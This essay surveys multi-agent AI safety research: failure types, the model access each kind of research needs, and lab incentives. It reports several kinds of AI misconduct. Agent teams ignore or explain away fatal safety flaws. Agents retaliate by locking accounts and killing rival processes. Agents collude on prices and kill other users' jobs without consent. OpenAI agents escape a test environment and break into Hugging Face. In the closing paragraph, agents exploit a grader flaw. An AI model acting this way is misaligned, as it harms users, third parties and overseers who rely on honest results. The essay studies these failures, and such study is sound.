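# Who should do multi-agent AI safety research, and where the researchers would come from

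## The problem and the institutions that could work on it

Multi-agent AI safety is the study of harms that arise when several AI systems interact, including harms that none of them would cause alone. These systems are AI agents, which are programs, usually built on a large language model, that work towards a goal over many steps by using software tools, editing files and sending messages. Companies now run agents in teams, and agents that work for different people have begun to interact in the same codebases, calendars and markets. Safety research and developers' pre-release tests have mostly dealt with one model at a time.

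A recent experiment shows what such research can miss. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The patient records were synthetic. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions set two targets: catch at least 95% of sepsis cases, and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. No program could meet both, so whoever wrote the program had to decide which target to give up. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the first target meant treating at least 27 people for $108,000, while the second allowed only $100,000 for all 100 patients.

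A team of agents sacrificed far more of the medical target than a single agent did when both ran on Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. The team's program caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. A manager agent had split the job into eight modules and given one to each of eight coder agents, who could not communicate directly with one another. The coders did their assigned work, but agents in teams were less likely to check the assembled program for safety failures. When they found one, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to another agent. Developers usually have good reason to train agents to stay within their instructions, but here that training meant no agent was responsible for checking whether patients would die.

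The experiment shows that this can happen but gives little evidence of how often. Its designers deliberately made the two targets conflict and chose a task on which earlier work had already found a gap between teams and single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other Anthropic models and 5 or less for two more. On a different task Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, so an operator could not have predicted the team's behaviour from the single agent's. The earlier work, *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), compared teams with single agents on 12 business tasks and found that teams scored higher on the business goal and lower on ethics. Single agents refused more of the dubious requests, but that explains only about a fifth of the ethics gap.

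Single-model alignment is research on making one AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Every agent in the sepsis team had been trained to do this. Multi-agent safety is research on harms that arise from interactions among AI systems, even when each system seems safe alone. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the field's broadest survey of risks, argues that single-model alignment cannot be enough, because capable agents that are each aligned with their own user may still produce disastrous results together, even if their goals are very similar.

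Jaques draws the border differently in *LLM Safety is a Multi-agent Problem*, arguing that even a chatbot and its user form a multi-agent system, because users adapt their tactics to the model while current safety training treats them as a fixed environment. On that view, much ordinary safety work belongs to both fields, which makes it harder to count the researchers in each. *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety*, an earlier essay on AI with general, human-like abilities, argued that nobody had yet given a compelling account of why many aligned AIs would be catastrophic in combination. The experiments answer only part of this doubt, since their worst outcome is a bad program or a wasted budget. Real incidents have gone further. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson describes agents that coordinated without permission during attacks on outside targets, though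 it is unclear how well aligned some of those agents were to begin with.

### One principal or several

A principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for. In a single-principal system, all the agents serve one principal, as in the sepsis team. In a multi-principal system, they serve different principals, whose interests may conflict. Most systems in use today have a single principal, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a joint funding call from 2026.

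The difference matters because it determines who can fix a problem. Srinivasan's group fixed the sepsis team by having the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work, and by making one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file. Together, these changes brought the team back to the standard of a single agent. A company that runs its own team of agents can make the same changes without asking anyone, and it has a reason to, since the faulty program is its own.

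*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared giving several users an agent each with having one agent serve them all. In its 77 scenarios, people share something scarce: a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a queue for merging code before a deadline, or a group order or booking. Groups with separate agents did worse in all four settings, even though the agents could message one another. With Anthropic's Opus 5 model, separate agents achieved 30% of the best possible value from the computing budget and 81% in the merge queue, compared with 64% and 92% for the single agent. For group orders and bookings, the single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often.

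When the researchers added a lead agent and told it to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight agents did better with the computing budget than the single agent had. But somebody has to appoint a lead, and Paliskara and colleagues point out that a shared workspace may not have one.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, sorts systems by the least governance shared by any two interacting agents. At one end, a single organisation governs every agent and can apply every control itself. In the middle, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, and none can act on the whole system alone. At the far end, agents interact on public infrastructure with no central authority. A firm's system can move along this scale without the firm intending it. If a customer sends their own agent to talk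 to the firm's service agent, for example, the system now has a second principal.

### How groups of agents fail

Hammond and colleagues distinguish three types of failure by asking what the agents want and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal and still fail to reach it. In one demonstration, researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5, a very old OpenAI model, on American rules for making way for an ambulance (pull over to the right) and another on Indian ones (pull left). Either rule works well if everybody follows it, but when the two copies shared a road, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes. Copies without the special training failed in 2.

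Conflict, in the broad sense, covers any case where agents with different goals end up with a result that could have been better for one of them without being worse for the others. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an example. Researchers told three copies of a model to rewrite the same piece of software, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. The agents mistook each other's interference for sabotage and retaliated. They locked one another's accounts, wrote scripts to kill rival processes, and disguised their own code as a competitor's. Overuse of a shared resource is also conflict. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents trying to get their own jobs run flooded a queue with 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

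Collusion is cooperation that harms people outside the group or defeats a rule meant to keep the agents independent. The standard real-world example involves software much simpler than language models. German petrol stations began to adopt price-setting algorithms in 2017, and a 2020 working paper by Assad and colleagues found that margins rose by 28% in markets with two competing stations. Language models can collude without years of practice. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product, which they all bought at the same wholesale cost. Textbook competition would drive the price down to that cost. Agents with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and agents without one matched each other's public prices to the penny.

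Better models may reduce some of these failures and worsen others. Hammond's group expects miscoordination to shrink as agents get better at communicating and at predicting one another, while conflict and collusion could get worse because they stem from the agents' goals. The evidence so far is mixed. In Anthropic's software dispute, 98% of runs with its Mythos 5 model ended in a truce, far more than with older models. But *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), a study of devices that compete for a limited resource, found that more sophisticated agents help or harm depending on how much of the resource is available per agent.

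The commercial incentives also differ. A team of agents that cannot coordinate is a poor product, so its maker will want to fix it. Sellers have less incentive to stop their agents from colluding, because collusion makes them more money at their customers' expense.

Hammond and colleagues add seven risk factors, conditions that make any of these failures more likely:

- information asymmetries, where some agents know things that others do not;
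- network effects, where a small change in one agent or connection alters the behaviour of the whole group;
- selection pressures, where training or market competition favours agents with undesirable habits;
- destabilising dynamics, where agents that adapt to one another set off feedback loops;
- problems of commitment and trust, where agents cannot make believable promises;
- emergent agency, where a group acquires goals or abilities that no member has (some researchers think general intelligence itself might first appear this way);
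- multi-agent security, meaning new openings for attack.

### Who could do the research

Four kinds of institution could do this research. Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, are the companies that train the most capable models. They control the models, how they are trained, and the records of what they do in use. University groups choose their own questions and do much of the training of new researchers. Nonprofit institutes set their own agendas and can bring together parties that would not otherwise meet, as the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Brookings Institution did at the 2026 workshop behind the foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*. Government bodies control public money and have the force of law, and some, like the UK's AI Security Institute, test frontier models themselves.

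In practice, different kinds of institutions work on this research together. The four people behind the sepsis experiment, for example, came from Harvard, a nonprofit institute and Anthropic. Google DeepMind wrote in *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) that "No single lab can solve multi-agent safety alone." One reason is that rival companies' agents will encounter each other and so need to be tested together, but each company has commercial secrets to protect. Hammond and colleagues suggest that governments could broker such tests. They also expect private actors, left to themselves, to do too little about multi-agent risks, because each would bear the cost of precautions that mostly benefit others.

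Economists would divide research tasks by comparative advantage, which depends on what each institution gives up to do a task. Giving each task to whichever institution does it best might give the labs everything, if they have the best models, the most computing power and many of the best researchers. As a made-up example, suppose a lab team and a university group of equal size can each spend a year on experiments with agents, on theoretical analyses of the rules agents should follow, or on a mixture of the two.

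| | Experiments in a full year | Analyses in a full year | What one analysis costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab team | 12 | 6 | 2 experiments |
| University group | 2 | 4 | half an experiment |

The lab team is better at both experiments and analyses. Suppose it spends eight months of the year on experiments and four on analyses, while the university group divides its year equally. The lab team produces 8 experiments and 2 analyses, and the university group produces 1 experiment and 2 analyses, for a total of 9 experiments and 4 analyses. If the lab team does only experiments and the university group does only analyses, the total is 12 experiments and 4 analyses. The field gains three experiments and still gets the same number of analyses, even though the lab team is better at the analyses the university group now does.

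The arithmetic depends on three conditions. The group's analyses must be as useful as the lab's would have been, the group must be able to write them without data that only the lab holds, and the lab must use the months it saves for safety experiments rather than for its next product. Whether real institutions meet these conditions depends on their access, skills and incentives, and the answer may differ across the field. So the first question is who should do which part of multi-agent safety.

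Multi-agent safety research could also draw people away from single-model alignment, because money for a new field goes largely to people, and some of them could do either kind of work. If a funder recruits ten researchers and six of them would otherwise have worked on single-model alignment, the displacement rate is 60%. If all ten would otherwise have been designing auctions or training software to play games, the rate is zero.

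## The kinds of research and the access each needs

Multi-agent safety research comes in six kinds, and some depend on the labs much more than others. Theory needs no models. A theorist can prove on paper, for example, that a rule for sharing a resource gives no agent a reason to lie. Simulation usually means running groups of agents on open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. A third kind tests frontier models through public interfaces, the paid services that let a program send requests to a model. In multi-agent training, researchers have agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, and then check whether the agents treat one another better. Monitoring means watching agents already in use for harms that no single agent's records would reveal. Protocols are rules for how agents deal with strangers: how an agent proves whom it acts for (identity), how others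 learn what it did before (reputation), and how it makes a promise they can rely on (commitment).

| Kind of work | Model access | Computing power | Data | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | None | Almost none | None, or published results to check predictions against | Game theory; mechanism design, which designs rules that lead self-interested participants to a desired outcome |
| Simulation with open-weight models | Weights | Rented or university chips | Scenarios that the researchers write | Machine learning, experiment design |
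| Tests of frontier models through public interfaces | Queries | Little of one's own, but a large bill for queries | Scenarios, with many runs of each | Software engineering, statistics |
| Changes to multi-agent training | Fine-tuning or weights for small trials, the training pipeline for a frontier model | More than any other kind | Training environments with several agents | Multi-agent reinforcement learning |
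| Monitoring of deployed agents | Deployment records | Moderate, since software has to read the logs | Logs, ideally from several companies | Security, data analysis |
| Protocols | Queries, to try to break them | Little | Examples of fraud and broken deals | Cryptography, security, economics, law |

These are typical needs, and some projects need less access. For example, the economists who found higher margins at German petrol stations worked from prices and never saw the pricing software.

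In June 2026 Google DeepMind and its partners offered up to $10 million for outside research in four areas: testbeds, the science of agent networks, agent infrastructure such as identity and reputation, and methods of oversight and control. Changing how models are trained is not a separate area, which makes sense if few outsiders could do this with a frontier model. The funding does cover monitoring. Only universities and other nonprofits can lead a project, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation, and they rarely hold records of a large population of agents. They can build a monitor and try it on simulated agents, but someone who has the real records must then run it.

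### Levels of model access

Model access is what a researcher may do with a model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box access (sending queries and reading the output), grey-box access (a limited view of the model's internals, and some fine-tuning) and white-box access (a full view of the internals).

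With query access, a researcher who sets up a group of agents can read every message they send and every file they change. That is enough to establish that the group fails in a given scenario, how often it fails, and whether new instructions help. It is not enough to rule a failure out, because no budget covers every situation and the results depend on which prompts the researcher tries. Charnock and colleagues add that queries have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. A secret signal between two colluding agents would be hard to find for much the same reason.

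Fine-tuning is further training on the researcher's own examples. It helps show what a model could do if modified, including harmful things its developer trained it to refuse. The experiment with American and Indian ambulance rules needed fine-tuning because the researchers had to teach two copies of one model different habits. Grey-box access can also include log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each word. A researcher could use them to estimate how close an agent came to accepting a price-fixing offer it declined, without sampling thousands of replies.

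A researcher with the weights can also read the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured what this adds. They trained small programs to detect lies by four open-weight language models, and scored each program by the chance that it would rate a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply. Guessing scores 0.5. With 3,000 example conversations but no activations, the detectors averaged 0.90. With activations from one layer, they averaged 0.92 with 100 conversations and 0.98 with 3,000. More layers added almost nothing. These scores were all for one type of lie. On types missing from their training examples, even the detectors with the most data and access averaged only 0.67.

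Activations mattered much less for another of their tasks, measuring how differently a simple model treats two groups of people. With a reasonably large detector, extra queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Goyal and colleagues explain that this quantity is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain it. The same reasoning should apply to the prices a group of agents charges or the share of a budget it wastes, which researchers can measure with queries alone. Activations are most useful for finding out whether agents are hiding something.

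The training pipeline comprises the data, environments and rewards that produced a model, along with the intermediate versions saved on the way. Access to it helps researchers establish why a model behaves as it does. The sepsis experiment, for example, raises the question of whether training agents to stay within their instructions makes them worse at looking after the whole job. Researchers could test this directly by training otherwise similar models with more or less of that training, then putting both kinds in teams. Open weights are not enough to answer such questions, because a download contains the result of training and often little of what went into it. The Decoder reported in August 2026 that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, wants investigators of serious incidents to be able to search the training data for similar behaviour. For more thorough investigations, METR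 suggests removing parts of the data to see whether the behaviour changes.

Deployment records show what agents did for real users, including how often failures happen outside experiments. But when a customer's agent haggles with a shop's agent built on a rival lab's model, each lab may have the messages but has only its own agent's reasoning and private instructions. Anthropic has its own deployment records and has run its own experiments, but it still reports a lot of uncertainty about what interactions between agents look like at scale.

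### What outsiders could get in 2025 and 2026

Structured access lets outsiders use a model and study some of its internals through a controlled interface, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Researchers have proposed it since at least 2022, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that outsiders could often still only query models, at the developer's discretion, and that access to internals, source code and training data was "highly limited". Evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 also had only about a week, according to Charnock and colleagues, although the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations.

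Pressure for deeper access grew after OpenAI agents escaped a test environment in 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

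In September 2026 the heads of several labs promised to host embedded assessments. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* defines these as giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model misses earlier dangers, such as a misaligned model acting inside the company before release. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that asks for full editorial control, no payment that depends on the findings, and several evaluating organisations at each lab.

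Labs have kept these promises to different degrees so far. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its assessments. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. One of them, Apollo Research, described its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months with "scoped rules of access", and may tell the public what limits they worked under. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed, though he thought the four assessors were good choices.

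Each of these arrangements covers only one company, which is a drawback for multi-agent research. Apollo Research's pilot will study whether OpenAI's models subvert their own or their successors' alignment and controls, which is mostly a single-model question. An embedded evaluator could still learn a lot from the records of a lab's own agent teams, and internal agent monitoring is one of the areas where GovAI recommends starting. METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and might be able to study how their agents interact by combining what it learns from each. But the labs have a reason to prevent this, because evaluators who serve several companies could carry one company's secrets to another, as Charnock and colleagues warn.

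Most university researchers get much simpler access. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten academic access programmes, six of them run by frontier labs. Nearly all provide credits, subscription seats or computing time, which pay for queries or for running open-weight models. Even these can be hard to use. In eight or nine of the ten programmes, the public terms did not make clear that a researcher could start the planned work without further action by the university. Lavinda won a workspace with 25 seats and asked the university whether students could use it. Eighteen days later, Lavinda had received only an automatic ticket.

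### Two studies that relied on queries

Two studies from autumn 2026 show how much researchers can learn by querying models. Srinivasan and colleagues ran five Claude models using Anthropic's toolkit for building agents. They tried each combination of model and team structure about 30 times on the sepsis task, and about as often on a second task, building a program to recommend news articles. They also tested teams that wrote consulting proposals. Having agents review one another's work, or giving them a group chat, did not reliably make teams as safe as single agents.

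They could also investigate why the teams did worse, because they had every agent's transcript. Another Claude model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the assembled program, noticed harm to patients, and tried to fix it. Across the five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than teams. Adjusting for those three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points, so the behaviours account for 84% of it. They may not have caused it, though, since the researchers randomly assigned the team structures but only observed how the agents then behaved. On the news task, the same behaviours accounted for 16% of the gap, which was not statistically significant.

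Paliskara and colleagues, an independent researcher and co-authors at Stanford and Anthropic, tested models from more developers: two from Anthropic, two from OpenAI and one from Alibaba. They didn't use every model in every setting, and they ran most scenarios 20 times. When agents shared a computing budget, a larger share of them stayed idle in larger teams. In teams of four, 66% of agents running Anthropic's Sonnet 5 took any action, compared with 10% in teams of sixteen, though the larger teams also faced different scenarios. Agents running OpenAI's and Alibaba's models killed or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while those running Anthropic's Opus 5 never did.

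Better instructions sometimes solved the problem. In the clinic, where agents had to fit urgent patients into a full calendar, teams of Opus 5 agents succeeded for 70.5% of patients. The success rate rose to 95.3% when the researchers told agents to insist on a same-day visit, to act on information about a patient even if it came through someone else, and to book before ending the call, compared with 84.3% for a single agent serving everyone.

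Both studies received support from Anthropic's fellowship programme, but their methods required only queries. An outside group with enough money could repeat most of the work on any model on general sale. Paliskara's group plans to release 74 scenarios. Running each one once with a team of Opus 5 agents processes about 3.4 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Running each one 20 times would take about 68 billion. Provider limits are another obstacle. In the clinic, they prevented 164 of the 480 planned runs with a single Alibaba agent from finishing, and the researchers could not afford to repeat them.

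Other questions would have needed a lab's help. Srinivasan's group changed the agents' roles and instructions, but this could not show whether different training would make those changes unnecessary. Paliskara and colleagues want future work to train agents to consider the welfare of other agents and their users. Doing that with a frontier model means working with its developer. Researchers would need deployment records to find out how often systems without a team lead fail in real use, and whether their users find their own remedies.

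### Seventy groups from five models

Every team in both studies ran on a single model, whereas agents that meet in a market or a shared codebase will often run on models from different developers. Suppose five developers have one model each. Testing the models alone takes five tests. If a group has four agents, and several of them may run on the same model, the number of possible groups is

C(5 + 4 − 1, 4) = C(8, 4) = 70.

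Five of these groups use one model throughout, 30 mix two models, 30 mix three, and five mix four. At 30 runs each, the single-model tests take 150 runs and the tests of all 70 groups take 2,100. The count of 70 assumes that all four agents have the same role. If one is a manager and the other three are interchangeable coders, there are 175 possible groups.

No lab controls all five models. Using only its own, a lab can run just one of the 70 groups. Another 34 combine its model with at least one rival's, and the remaining 35 don't include its model. Once all five models are on sale, anyone with enough money, including a university, can run all 70 groups through public interfaces as well as a lab can. Tests that take place before release, or that need more than queries, require all five companies to cooperate, and antitrust law may limit what they can share.

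Results from teams whose agents all run the same model may be a poor guide to mixed teams. Paliskara's figures don't show what would happen if two Opus 5 agents, which never interfered with others' jobs, shared a budget with two agents that often did. Runs with interference usually scored higher overall than runs of the same scenario without it, so a mixed team might do better as a group while the users of the more restrained agents lost out.

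Researchers could save a lot of work if they could predict a group's behaviour from pairs of agents, since five models make only 15 pairs, including each model paired with itself. But participation drops in larger teams, which suggests that results from small groups don't always hold for larger ones. Working out when they do is a good task for theorists, who need no model access to begin.

### Do results on open-weight models carry over?

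Open-weight models let outside researchers read activations, retrain the model, and run the same version again years later, which closed models mostly prevent. By mid-2026, open-weight models were 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models on common benchmarks, depending on the ability tested. This short gap would matter little if the behaviour of groups of models changed slowly and steadily as the models improved.

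The results from Srinivasan's group suggest that tests on weaker models can mislead researchers about stronger ones. The two models that showed almost no safety gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis task, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1, were the less capable ones in the study. Someone who could test only those two would have concluded that teams were nearly as safe as single agents. On the news task, a researcher with only weaker models would have expected too much trouble from Mythos Preview. All five models came from one company, and an open-weight model from another developer differs in its training as well as its ability.

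Findings about which arrangement works better seem to carry over more reliably than findings about how much better it works. In the clinic, when information about a patient arrived in pieces, a single agent serving everyone beat a team for all five models, but the margin ranged from 8 to 36 points. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) also reports that two models working together did worse than one alone. Remedies can transfer too. Combining a safety specification with a safety lead was the most reliable remedy on both of Srinivasan's programming tasks, though it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6 on the news task.

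Methods that depend on a model's internals may transfer less well from open-weight models to closed ones. Given only the text of a reply, Goyal and colleagues' lie detectors scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma, both open-weight models. Full access added 0.21 on Mistral but only 0.08 on Gemma. Because the gain varies this much between two open-weight models, neither result reliably predicts what a researcher would gain from access to a closed model's internals.

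Open-weight experiments are therefore best for finding failures, working out how they happen and developing remedies. Researchers can then query current frontier models to check whether the same failures occur and the same remedies work, at a fraction of the cost of searching those models from the start. This approach would miss failures that appear only in the strongest models, as it largely would have missed the sepsis failure. Finding such failures requires tests on the frontier models themselves, and if a model is not yet on sale, its developer has to run the tests or give someone else access.

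## What frontier labs study and what they leave out

Labs decide how to train their models and which tests to run before release, so much of multi-agent safety depends on what they choose to study. A common argument is that they will leave out the important problem of harms between different companies' agents, because a lab gains from making its own product safe and useful but those harms fall on everyone.

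Suppose testing how five labs' agents behave together would cost $1 million and prevent $3 million of harm, spread evenly over the five labs' customers. A lab that paid for the test alone would spend $1 million to save its own customers $600,000. Even if it cared about their losses as much as its own money, it wouldn't run the test, although the total benefit is three times the cost. The labs could split the bill and pay $200,000 each, if they could agree on what to test and were willing to share unreleased models. But splitting the bill doesn't help when the harm falls on people who aren't any lab's customers, as when sellers' agents fix prices.

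If the argument is right, we would expect labs to study teams of their own agents closely, because those teams are products, and to mostly neglect encounters between agents from different companies.

### One system becomes many

Half of this argument comes from *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), which classified uses of AI by how many people and how many AI systems take part. One person handing tasks to one system is single/single delegation, and several people using several systems is multi/multi delegation. An institution counts as one person if it is organised well enough to act like one. Critch and Krueger observed that most research on catastrophic risks from AI had dealt with the single/single case.

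Critch and Krueger didn't expect the case of one person delegating to one AI system to last, a view they called the multiplicity thesis. Once someone can delegate effectively to one powerful system, outsiders will want a share of the control, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The company that built it will want to sell copies, and rivals will want to build their own.

If Critch and Krueger are right, good single-model research can lead to harm. A breakthrough could make AI systems reliable enough to sell, and companies may then release several, each working for a different customer, before anyone has studied how the systems will affect one another. Research on single systems still helps with that study, but further work is needed. Critch and Krueger therefore advised counting the benefits of research separately from the benefits of deployment.

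Critch and Krueger also considered whether people could manage without preparing technical solutions in advance. Optimists can point to the Montreal Protocol, which banned ozone-damaging chemicals 14 years after scientists discovered the problem. Pessimists can point to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when competing firms' trading algorithms helped cause a sudden, brief collapse in the American stock market. Critch and Krueger left the question open, but thought it wise to start the technical work before anyone needed the results.

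The claim about commercial incentives came five months later. Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, scored ten fields by how much they help prevent AI from posing risks on the scale of human extinction, and by how far their technical progress falls short of what is needed. Critch called the scores entirely subjective. Six of the fields show the pattern, with all scores out of ten:

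| Field | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning (teaching AI systems what people want) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Robustness in unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Limiting side effects | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Computational social choice (turning many people's preferences into one decision) | 7 | 5 | 4 |
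| Accountability | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Companies need products that work reliably and understand their customers, so Critch expected them to pay for robustness and preference learning anyway. The low score for multi-agent reinforcement learning is more surprising, because Critch expected plenty of progress in that field. But he thought companies would mostly use it to deploy fleets of fast-interacting machines. Even research on cooperation could help agents cooperate in ways that harm people. On this view, labs will study how agents interact, but that research alone won't make the interactions safe.

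Critch also distinguished accidents, in which an agent botches a job for its own user, from externalities, in which it harms someone else. Externalities are harder to detect, and they are hardest to avoid when two or more parties cause them together. Research on side effects was mostly about accidents.

As a remedy, Critch proposed that researchers anticipate what the public would later demand of AI companies and publish ways to meet those demands. A company can easily dismiss a proposed rule as impossible if the necessary technique is ten years away, but less easily if the technique is one year away, and less easily still if it already exists.

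### Objections to the argument

Paul Christiano, one of the alignment researchers who replied under Critch's post, questioned the assumption that companies release a product once its reliability reaches a fixed level. Under that assumption, better reliability research brings the release forward but leaves the released product no more reliable than it would have been. Christiano thought it more plausible that companies weigh several qualities together. For example, if a product is ready when its scores for reliability and speed add up to 10, a company that would have released it at 6 for reliability and 4 for speed might, after a breakthrough, release it at 8 and 2, giving the public a more reliable product. Critch answered that reliability dominates these decisions so strongly that one can treat it as the only factor.

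Christiano also asked what technical research on multi/multi delegation would add. If each AI system does what its user wants, firms and governments can use such systems too, and systems that represent people can deal with one another through markets and democracies. Christiano thought improving those institutions was one of the most important things anyone could do, but not necessarily a job for computer scientists. Critch replied that making everyone more powerful doesn't automatically make a society healthier. He argued that AI systems have to be transparent and visibly fair from the start to fit into society.

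The commenter Nisan doubted that the market would provide even single-model alignment, since companies might release products with slipshod alignment that still passed internal review and triggered no immediate lawsuits. In that case, Nisan argued, both kinds of research would need special effort. Rohin Shah was more optimistic about both, and had put the risk of an existentially bad alignment failure at 10% without special intervention, mainly because developers have strong incentives to avoid one. Shah also expected ordinary governance to cope better than Critch did. Koen Holtman, who had worked for a medical equipment company, pointed out that regulators already make such companies document every step of development and can keep their products off the market. Holtman argued that regulators could do the same with AI without waiting for new research.

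These objections are compatible with the claim that companies spend most readily on what their customers value, but they weaken the case for basing a research agenda on it. Some of the problems companies neglect may call for better laws or institutions rather than more research. And if Nisan is right, a field can have strong commercial backing and still be short of researchers.

### Eighty papers and none on multi-agent safety

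*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) reviewed 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024, and assigned each to the category that fitted it best. Thirty-one papers were about improving the human feedback used in training, and 19 were about interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a model. Ten were about robustness, nine were about safety evaluations, and none were about multi-agent safety.

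Because companies keep some research private, Delaney and colleagues also asked what a company would gain from each kind. They considered three incentives:

- **Reputation.** When one AI system fails, everyone can see who built it. When a failure emerges from several companies' systems, it may be unclear whom to blame, so no company has much reputation at stake.
- **Regulation.** The same uncertainty about responsibility makes it hard for governments to write effective rules, which leaves companies with less to comply with.
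- **Usefulness.** Customers will want agents that can cooperate with other agents, so here the incentive is real.

The researchers expected multi-agent safety to become more relevant to companies as they built more agents, but thought that uncertainty about who is to blame might still hold the work back. They concluded that the field might progress slowly without help from governments, philanthropists, universities or civil society. They also mentioned that trade secrets and antitrust concerns make joint testing difficult.

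The count is weak evidence by itself because the 80 papers weren't a random sample of the labs' safety research. A random sample of that size with no papers on multi-agent safety would suggest a true share below about 4%, since a share of 3.7% would produce that result only 5% of the time. To be included in this sample, a paper had to either appear on a company's website, or have a first author from the company and certain safety terms in its title. *Melting Pot 2.0*, a DeepMind paper on testing whether agents cooperate, had none of those terms in its title. DeepMind also had a whole team for game theory and multi-agent research, though the team didn't describe its work as safety. Senior figures from Anthropic and DeepMind sat on the board of the Cooperative AI Foundation. Delaney and colleagues reported all this themselves, and said the count of zero understated what the companies were doing.

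In a comment on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a post about the study on the forum LessWrong, Arthur Conmy estimated that the study had missed about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability papers. Delaney replied that most of the missing papers Conmy listed fell outside the search rules, and that adding them by hand would treat the companies inconsistently. Another commenter, Ryan Greenblatt, objected to counting papers at all, since a count doesn't measure how good they are.

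The analysis of incentives is more useful than the count of papers because it gives a prediction to check against the next two years. AI control, which tries to keep models from doing damage even if they are misaligned, also had zero papers. Delaney and colleagues still expected the labs to take it up if outsiders showed that it was promising, because they saw no conflict with the companies' interests. But they saw the difficulty of assigning blame as a lasting obstacle for multi-agent safety.

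### What the labs studied in 2025 and 2026

Google DeepMind soon published work on the neglected case in *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), which considers how general intelligence might first appear in a network of specialised agents, none of which has it alone. For example, one agent might find company filings, a second extract the figures and a third analyse the trend, while a fourth assigns the work and assembles a financial report. If enough such agents can find and hire one another, the network might gradually become able to do almost anything. No single developer would have built this general intelligence, and it might emerge without anyone noticing.

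The paper proposes four layers of defence: market rules, safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. The market would run in a controlled environment cut off from the open internet and real financial systems, and people would check the agents' outputs before they affected the outside world. Observers would track which tasks groups of agents can routinely do that no member can do alone, to detect whether a network is becoming generally intelligent. The paper reports no experiments, but it does show that a lab will pay five of its researchers to think about agents the lab doesn't control.

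DeepMind used its own model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, in a large experiment in which 100 agents tried to prove 71 mathematical statements, some easy and some still unsolved. It warned the agents that it would reject any attempt to get round the verification. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes the results in *Import AI 472*. The agents solved 37 problems in the first 57 minutes. Then one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. The shared library displayed every accepted solution, so the trick spread, and 27 minutes later the agents had used the flaw to get the other 34 problems accepted.

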